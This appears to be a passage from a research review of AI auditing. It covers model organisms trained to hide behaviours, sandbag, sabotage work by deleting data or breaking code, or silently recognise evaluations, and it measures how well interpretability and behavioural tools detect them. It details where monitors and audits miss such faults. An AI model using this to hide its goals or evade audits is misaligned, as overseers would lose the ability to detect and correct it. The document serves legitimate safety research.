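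No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. Both versions had supervised training against confession. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

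### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Before these runs, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a judge model that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each tool output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well but then did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations for it.

Agents often don't use a good tool, or use it badly. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could prefill the model's responses, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have said anyway. This explains why scaffolding made so much difference, since the agent no longer has to invent the inputs.

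A noisy tool can also distract the agent from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did, and half of them used those questions to follow Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but their successes at finding a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering was more misleading, because the steered model often confessed to faults it didn't have.

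Even good evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For example, one model hardcodes answers to test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, when Petri's black-box summaries described one model's steadily growing enthusiasm, agents mistook it for sycophancy. The judge in the earlier test had an easier task because it only had to recognise evidence for a behaviour it already knew. The same difference between confirming a fault and searching for one made the image studies hard to pass.

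Because of this gap, a tool's output can contain information about the behaviour without an audit finding it. Strong evidence from the judge supports only the claim that the information is in the output. An agent's failure, in turn, doesn't show that the activations lack the information. AuditBench scores a whole procedure: the tool, the filters on its output, the agent, the limit of 25,000 tokens and the rule allowing ten guesses. A developer that wants to rely on an audit has to validate the procedure it will actually use, including any people who read the results, and run the test again when a better agent replaces Haiku 4.5.

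Changing the tool's design can matter just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty-steering tool, using new examples to find the direction and applying it in a different way. On models trained on documents, agents with the new tool succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The poor result for honesty steering in AuditBench therefore applies to one version of the tool. The rebuilt version, a white-box tool, performs about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model, but it has not been tested on the harder models trained on transcripts.

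### Checking the planted models

A miss counts against an auditor only if the model has the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 models show their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama does. They also made versions from a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench against the unmodified Qwen model, using criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be 95% confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than the original. Seven of the 13 passed. A subtle behaviour could fail these strict criteria and still matter, but an auditor's failure to find the behaviour in one of the other six models would be hard to interpret.

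Planting a behaviour can also leave unintended clues. In transcripts from their first set of models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the target sometimes continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. Of the 2,240 transcripts with this defect, 2,235 came from models trained with KTO, because about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the defect fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms by the classifier used to detect it.

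The correction makes older comparisons less certain. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to new models. On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But the best black-box tool reaches 58.0% in the latest version of the benchmark, so only a test on the corrected models would show whether the adapter is still ahead.

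The adapter was less successful on a copy of the reward-model target. With it, the model described 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with two without it. It never described the hidden objective, so the adapter would have lost under the rules of the original game.

### Audits that include sound models

The teams in the reward-model game all examined the same faulty model. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it no way to answer that there was none. They did take readings from the original models, but only to check the tools. AuditBench audited 56 models with planted behaviours and no unmodified ones. All three therefore measured how often auditors find a fault, not how often they would accuse a sound model. On AuditBench, every run ends with ten guesses, even when the agent has found nothing, so on a sound model all ten could be false accusations.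 (The original Llama may have faults of its own, so some of the guesses marked wrong may be real discoveries.)

Shenoy and colleagues tested for false alarms and found many. When they attached the adapter to a model without the behaviours it was trained to report, it tended to report behaviours from its training set that the model didn't have. This problem was worst on the original model. They also tested the adapter on two models trained to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The adapter reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. Such reports were only about twice as common for the sandbagging models, so a single report is weak evidence that a model sandbags.

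Those two models came from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which counted false alarms in its scoring. For each game, a red team of three or four people supplied five models, each either sound or a sandbagger. To win clearly, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every sound model no more than 50%, with understandable evidence for each accusation. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten detection methods in the study, some of them white-box, reliably identified the sandbaggers.

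Anthropic tested another of its agents on models with and without planted behaviours. This agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it, and in 88% of runs the test correctly separated the two kinds of model. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The result is encouraging for confirming a suspected fault, but the agent was told which fault to test for. A third agent searched for unspecified problems and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many worrying transcripts it produced.

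*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a real release audit. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally does this job for Anthropic's releases then had two hours to judge all five models. He identified every one correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

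On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in the individual transcripts, but here again the evidence disappeared at a later step, when the auditor averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Validating only the transcript scores would therefore have made the automated audit look better than it was.

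Treutlein and colleagues tested behavioural auditing, not interpretability, and had not trained the saboteur models to hide. Their two sound models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. AuditBench could help to estimate one if its researchers added unmodified models and models with harmless planted habits, and let the agent report that it had found nothing wrong. They could then measure whether a tool that finds more faults also produces more false alarms.

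## Whether planted behaviours stand in for natural ones

Even with sound models added, AuditBench could measure only how well auditors find faults that researchers planted. A developer wants to find faults that arose by accident, and a tool's success rate applies to those only if planted and accidental faults leave similar evidence. The planted behaviour is the criterion for judging the tool, so it needs validating too. Researchers borrow the term "model organism" from biology for a language model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In biology too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), philosophers are still examining how model organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them.

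### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To make a model organism, researchers usually fine-tune a finished chat model, which means training it further on a small dataset about the planted behaviour. Ordinary training covers many topics, but if every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever it is reading. A tool could then pick up the topic without detecting how the planted behaviour works.

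Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this effect in 33 models. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word and one to prefer cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With the difference added, the cat model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about "cozy cat coffee".

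An agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With these readings and five exchanges with the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent with 50 exchanges but no readings did so for 39%. Details were harder to recover, and the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. For a model with false beliefs about baking, naming the subject was enough to count towards the 91%, but an auditor would also need to know that the beliefs were false.

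To test whether the models had overfitted to their narrow data, the researchers took the part of each activation that lay along the difference direction and replaced it with the original model's value. In all three models, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two models and got slightly worse in the third, by about as much as when the researchers replaced other directions. These results mostly support the overfitting explanation. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so the 91% is weak evidence about faults that arise during such training.

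Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false belief and added ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 texts made a large difference, and with 40,000 the agents' average grade never rose above 2. But mixing also weakened the false belief itself, especially in one small Llama model. A trace may therefore fade because the training is more realistic or because the model learned less of the behaviour.

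Narrow training can affect what a model says as well as its activations. In *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025), Slocum recalls planting false facts in models to build an auditing test, which proved too easy because the models brought up those facts in loosely related conversations. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) found something similar in the Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models. When no instruction mentioned PRISM-4, the invented AI system in their training documents, 15.2% of 18,584 replies still referred to it or its invented maker. In a sample of these replies, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. AuditBench's main results use Llama models, so these figures don't directly apply to them.

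### The same quirk planted in different ways

Comparing training methods is fair only if the resulting models show the behaviour equally strongly. Suppose a tool succeeds on 60% of attempts with one model and 30% with another, but the first model shows the behaviour in 80% of relevant conversations and the second in 20%. The tool may do better on the first model because the behaviour is stronger there. AuditBench varied its training methods without matching the strength of the behaviour, so differences in strength could explain the differences it found between methods.

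Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for strength in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They built 61 models from two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, six of which trained a finished model on example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better one.

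The seventh method, integrated DPO, most closely resembles how a quirk might arise by accident. The researchers repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, but changed or added pairs so that less than 2.5% of the data carried the quirk.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test prompts, nearly all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's. The exceptions were the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which showed the quirk slightly less often. Unrelated prompts triggered a quirk at most 1% of the time. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from their main results because the quirk was apparent in the OLMo versions' ordinary replies.

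The quirks still differed in strength. Among the OLMo models, the submarine quirk appeared in about 75% to 81% of relevant replies and the Italian-food quirk in only 9% to 15%. The study is therefore better suited to comparing training methods within a quirk than to showing which quirk is inherently easiest to find.

The researchers also made 96 distilled models, or students. For each one, they trained a clean copy of one base model on replies from a quirky teacher built on the other base model. A student can learn the quirk only from the teacher's normal replies, not directly from the unusual text used to train the teacher.

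To test activation oracles, the researchers ran each model and its reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and gave the oracle the differences in their activations. A language model that didn't know the quirk read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what had changed, and judges marked the guess. Average success rates were:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle success |
|---|---|
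| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO alone | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given DPO after its normal training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

As in the secret-word example, suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the behaviour is present and her tool never raises false alarms. A negative result should lower her estimate to 37% if the tool's hit rate is 41.1%, but only to 47% if it is 10.8%. An auditor who chooses the wrong kind of planted model could therefore be reassured by a result that is almost uninformative.

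The comparison with students is less controlled than the one between training methods, because every student had a different base model from its teacher and some students showed the submarine quirk up to 11 points less often than their teachers. These differences seem too small to explain the whole drop from 41.1% to 16.3%, which occurred with every quirk and on both base models.

No single ranking of training methods held across quirks, tools and base models. Integrated DPO was almost always the hardest or second hardest for oracles and steering, but the order of the other methods varied. Repeating the submarine training with newly generated examples generally made the quirk harder to read, even though it was as strong as before. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which most tools struggled to read anyway.

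Mixing in unrelated data also did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the oracles' success twice, raised it twice and barely changed it four times. These results conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, perhaps partly because Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed while adding other text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk. Equal strength in one pair of OLMo cake models took 6,752 cake examples in the mixed version and 2,688 in the unmixed one, and the extra examples could have restored some of the trace. But the two studies also differ in their quirks, models and tools, and Szablewski and colleagues later found many duplicates in one of the datasets they had mixed in.

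### With and without a reference model

The strongest results in both studies depend on a reference model, usually a version of the audited model from before the planted training. Subtracting the reference model's activations from the audited model's removes much of what both represent about the text, so the quirk stands out in what remains.

Logit lens results can depend heavily on having a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final layer of a submarine model trained only on example conversations about the quirk. When they used the difference from the reference model, words related to the quirk received about 69% of the probability, compared with about 0.001% when they used the model's own activations. Activation oracles also generally did better with a reference model. For the Italian-food quirk, their success varied widely between training methods with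 a reference but was roughly constant without one, so removing the reference changed how the training methods compared as well as the scores.

Szablewski and colleagues warn that many frontier models have no natural reference model to compare against. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but these differ from the final one in everything the model learned in between, not just in one fault. Minder and colleagues tried a harder comparison of this kind, using a version from before chat training as the reference for some of their false-belief models. The agent did about as well as it had in the easier comparison, perhaps because the narrow training left a stronger trace than the chat training. A fault that arose during broad training might not stand out this way.

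### Measuring realism

A model organism can also be unrealistic because its training damaged it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking for damage as well as strength, by comparing each organism with the model it came from:

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | How often it appears with its trigger, and how rarely without it |
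| Knowledge | Accuracy on general questions and, where relevant, specialist ones |
| Conversation | A judge model's rating of replies on a chat benchmark |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning on maths problems from the original's |
| Natural activations | How many words recovered from activation differences on unrelated text reveal the training topic |

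The first test of these criteria used 80 small models from an existing set called Pando. Each model followed a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car, and had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". In one example, a model asked to explain its decision gave no reasons, which leaves a black-box auditor little evidence. Conversation scores averaged 86% of the original model's, but naturalness of reasoning averaged only 47%. After retraining with DPO, the rules tended to become easier to find with the logit lens in the models whose knowledge and conversation recovered most.

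Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that kept more of their original knowledge (correlation 0.76), conversed better (0.61) and reasoned more naturally (0.58). The models differed in which of three quirks they had, so the correlations may partly reflect which quirks were easier to plant and read. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a more realistic model is always harder to audit. Narrow training may make a behaviour easier to find by leaving a trace, or harder by damaging the model.

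The relationship was less consistent in a new set of medical models. Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients or prefer low doses for Asian patients, regardless of the clinical evidence. An agent audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. For the bias about Asian patients, the Jacobian lens produced more relevant words in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For the bias about women, it produced fewer in models that conversed better (correlation −0.40).

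The models also revealed some biases more openly than others. When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. The auditor had the most success with race and the least with age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering made audits of the age bias worse. In one model, the steered reply mentioned lithium, which led the auditor to pursue a false theory about bipolar disorder and never test the patient's age. A test set containing only one of these biases would have given a misleading picture of the tools.

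Wang and colleagues recommend training model organisms with DPO instead of directly on target responses, because the medical models trained with DPO kept more of their expertise. They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. Mixing gave the models' reasoning a recognisable style, such as more bullet points, and the models' activations carried almost no trace of the training topic even without it. This advice need not contradict Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing for models with strong traces. Researchers can measure the trace first and mix in other data only if there is a trace to remove.

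Their third recommendation is to merge the trained model with the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the merged model keeps the full effect of the training, and at q = 0 it is the original model. For one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Lowering q further restored more medical accuracy, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after merging. Across all attempts with the age bias, only 13 of 135 merged models met the thresholds.

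Wang and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and that researchers could optimise for the criteria without making a model more realistic. Arcadia Alignment gives a similar warning about its own measures, which include how coherent a model's preferences are. A reader replied that some of the declines Arcadia found should be expected, because a model trained to speak poetically shouldn't follow precise instructions as well as before.

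If researchers apply the criterion for natural activations by keeping only the models whose activation differences reveal nothing, tools that read those differences will do badly on the test set by design. Researchers can report how much each model's activation differences reveal, but they shouldn't use this measure to select models for testing those tools.

### The case for known answers

Planted faults remain attractive because researchers know what they planted and can calculate a detection rate. The forum comment *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* adds that artificial problems may represent future AI systems better than today's natural problems do, because future systems may recognise tests and scheme against their evaluators. Researchers can train a model to hide a secret now instead of waiting for one that does so on its own.

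How much realism a planted model needs depends on its purpose. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes natural organisms, which show how failures could arise in plausible training, from worst-case organisms, which are meant to be harder than any real case. He puts AuditBench in the worst-case group. If a worst-case model is in fact harder, a tool that succeeds on it should also succeed on a real fault. But training AuditBench's models not to confess doesn't guarantee that their activations are hard to read. An activation oracle can therefore find a model easy to audit even if it is a worst case for an interviewer.

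If training has damaged a planted model, a tool's failure on it may be due to the damage or to the tool. Models with known answers are still indispensable for comparing tools and finding out when they fail, but a tool's success rate on one kind of planted model doesn't estimate its chance of catching a natural fault. Ward suggests building the same kind of model in several independent ways and placing more confidence in results that recur. Tests on behaviour nobody planted can then show whether those results hold beyond artificial cases.

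### Choosing a test set

A developer could assemble a more informative test set as follows:

1. Choose several behaviours, including some that appear only in particular situations and some that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Plant each one by at least three routes, such as example conversations, invented documents and integrated DPO. If repeating the original training costs too much, distillation from a DPO-trained teacher is a cheaper way to get difficult cases.
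2. Use at least two base models, and distil each planted model into a student. To separate the effect of distillation from that of changing the base model, also include some students with the same base model as their teacher. These students may pick up traits through hidden patterns in the teacher's replies, so report them separately.
3. Match the strength of each behaviour across routes on prompts that the training didn't use. With 435 prompts and a behaviour that appears half the time, the difference between two models' measured rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 100 prompts it is about 7 points, too imprecise to confirm a match within 6. Check ordinary prompts as well, so that a model that constantly reveals its quirk doesn't count as a match.
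4. Measure each model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning against the original's. Report results for damaged models separately, since discarding them after seeing the audit scores could bias the comparison.
5. Add sound models that have had the same amount of harmless training. An untouched copy of the reference model would be too easy to clear, because its activations wouldn't differ from the reference at all.
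6. Run every tool with and without a reference model. For the first condition, use the kind of reference that would be available in a real audit, such as a checkpoint from before the last stage of training.

Combining four behaviours, three routes and two base models gives 24 planted models. Adding one student of each brings the total to 48, not counting sound models. Many of these share a behaviour or a teacher, so they aren't 48 independent tests. The developer should report results separately for each behaviour and route, and use the weakest relevant result when arguing that a tool would have found a fault. If a tool succeeds on models trained on example conversations but fails on integrated ones, an average would hide its failure on the cases closest to ordinary training.

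## Predicting natural behaviour and unspoken internal states

Researchers can test a tool on behaviour that arose naturally by checking whether its output helps predict something the model has not yet done. They can see the outcome quickly by changing a prompt and running the model again.

### What a changed prompt would do

An explanation of a model's behaviour has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict how the model would behave on altered versions of the input. Suppose an auditor says a model gave bad advice because the user sounded angry. A calm version of the same message should then get better advice. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

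Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied this standard to behaviour nobody had planted. (Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles.) Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses for unexpected behaviour and, when it finds some, writes a yes-or-no question about whether a single response shows it. It then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses to each version.

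In one of these investigations, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names evidently misled the model. When Opus renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. It appeared 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script made little difference.

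The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard everything in between. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured shift of 30 could easily come from a real shift of 15 or 45. The false claims are hard to spot because each names a cause that Opus had selected for testing.

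The labels are counts of what the model did, so they stay valid even if Opus misunderstood why. This makes them a better criterion than another model's opinion of an explanation.

### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some versions of the agent could also call one interpretability tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the agent chose a question and a stretch of the transcript. With a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a reading for each. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models acting as the agent:

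| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any agent an advantage over reading the transcript, and two made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3 8B. It also didn't change when agents were allowed more or fewer tool calls, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool.

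The tools affected the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 judged 63% of the true claims correctly, down from 73%, and 81% of the false ones, up from 74%. Its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to about 71.5%. The descriptions mostly made it more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect.

To judge a claim, an agent needs to know whether something in the prompt causes the behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the possible cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge model checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions and found the cause stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every token, instead of only those the agent chose, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but most of that information was already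 in the transcript, and adding the hints to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUC by only 0.001.

In one case the autoencoder's descriptions misled the agent. A user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The agent without the descriptions noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

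### Limits of the null result

The agents had read-only access. Editing the prompt would have let them run the experiment they were supposed to predict, and patching or steering the activations would have come close to that. The study therefore provides no evidence about methods that work by intervention.

Nobody knows how well a perfect instrument would do on these claims, since some edits may have effects that no one could foresee. If 0.82 is close to the best possible score, the tools could have added little. Another of the study's experiments suggests they could have added at least a little. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. On new claims that had passed the study's quality filters, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. On the full set, including claims with vague causes, they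 beat it by 0.015 and 0.033. This advantage probably didn't come from introspection, because Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3 8B's behaviour just as well after training on the same data about it.

The task is also only a proxy, since anyone who can rerun a model doesn't need to predict the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues reply that auditors ask questions of the same form when they can't check the answer, and that a tool that fails when the answer is known deserves less trust when it isn't. Their argument is reasonable for claims that a model did one thing because of another. It should worry anyone who infers why a model stopped early from a description of its activations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

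The null result is weaker evidence against claims that a concept is merely present in the activations. Planted quirks are easier to read partly because they introduce a concept that is missing from the prompt, whereas the causes in this study were already in the prompt. An unspoken suspicion of being tested is similar to a planted quirk in this way, because the prompt may never mention a test.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

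To check whether a tool detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. The model's written output is a poor guide to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test settings when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned without being asked that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time.

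In that paper, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a model to supply the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 invented documents about X100, a family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on reasoning from which another model had removed every mention of evaluation and the marker. When using the model, they state in its instructions that it belongs to the X100 family.

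The model printed the marker on 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in 14.8% of real conversations. It also printed the marker on 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. That rate rose to 94.3% when the instructions added that the model was being evaluated, and fell to zero when they said it wasn't.

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens and 18 ways of reading an activation oracle. They built all of these from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the marker meant, and took readings before the marker appeared. The most informative place was the last token before the model began to reason. The best version of each method had these AUCs there:

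| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with varying test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tasks with placeholders that hint at a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these medians overstate performance. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562. The researchers also chose the best versions after seeing the scores. At the same position, the 95th percentile for 12 directions unrelated to evaluation was 0.692, higher than the best probe's median. The oracle had a similar problem. The original model, with no oracle training, reached 0.580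 when the researchers chose its best reading in the same way.

The probe and the lens both did better on real conversations, scoring about 0.8, and slightly higher when the instructions said that a customer was using the model. That could be enough to choose which conversations people should read first. It is weaker support for using either method in a safety audit, where the prompts look more like those in the last two datasets.

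### Whether the marker is a fair criterion

A low score can also result from a flawed criterion. Psychologists call a criterion contaminated when something other than the construct affects it. For example, if managers see applicants' test scores before rating their work, they may rate the high scorers more kindly, and the test will seem to predict performance. A criterion can also be deficient, meaning it misses part of the construct.

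The marker seems to have both faults. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original model wrote about 3,176 of the same prompts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank the prompts identically, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the rankings are opposite. Tau was 0.42 for remarks that a question looked like a test item, but −0.09 for remarks that the user might be trying to test the model. The marker appeared on 72.4% of prompts that had drawn the first kind of remark and only 10.6% of those that had drawn the second.

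The marker therefore mostly records whether a prompt looks like an exam question. A tool could score well against it by detecting only multiple-choice formatting, or score badly despite correctly detecting suspicion about the user's motives. The marker also rarely appeared in simulated office scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail or other harm. The rate was 0.4% even when the instructions announced an evaluation, probably because the training data contained nothing similar. The marker's absence in these scenarios can't show that the model was unaware of being evaluated.

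Donnelly and colleagues call their setting easy because the model relies on conspicuous cues. That description is fair for recognising exam questions, and the tools' weak results there are a real failure. But the study can't establish how well the tools detect the model's suspicion about intent, which matters more to a safety auditor.

One of its experiments also shows that steering with a direction can change whether a model treats a prompt as a test, even if the direction doesn't identify which prompts the model already treats that way. The researchers computed a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Adding this direction to the activations raised the marker rate on EvalAwareBench from 11.7% to 56.4%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 0.2%. As a probe, however, the same direction had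 a median AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing.

### The case for natural-language autoencoders

The most favourable evidence on unspoken suspicion comes from natural-language autoencoders, which Donnelly and colleagues did not test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on transcripts from 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the autoencoder's 50 descriptions referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. The same procedure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so an evaluation with a flag rate just above 5% may be no different from ordinary use.

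These readings could still reflect text that resembles a test rather than the model's suspicion. Steering helps separate the two because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The autoencoder's readings moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered towards or away from awareness of being tested. However, they computed the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the autoencoder may only have described what they added.

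Another of their experiments is more convincing because it measured the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that revealed a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's description of one token in the instructions and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit had not mentioned odd numbers, so the description had captured something the model's choice depended on, at least in this toy setting.

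The autoencoder has also led researchers to a hypothesis they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, which could not have read about the case, and asked for likely causes. One model named the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other in six. A tool could still help an auditor choose among such guesses, but CHIVE tested roughly that ability and found no benefit.

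Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that have known answers but resemble an auditor's questions. In one test, they gave texts to Qwen3 8B and asked for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the text itself, so the activations held information that Qwen couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

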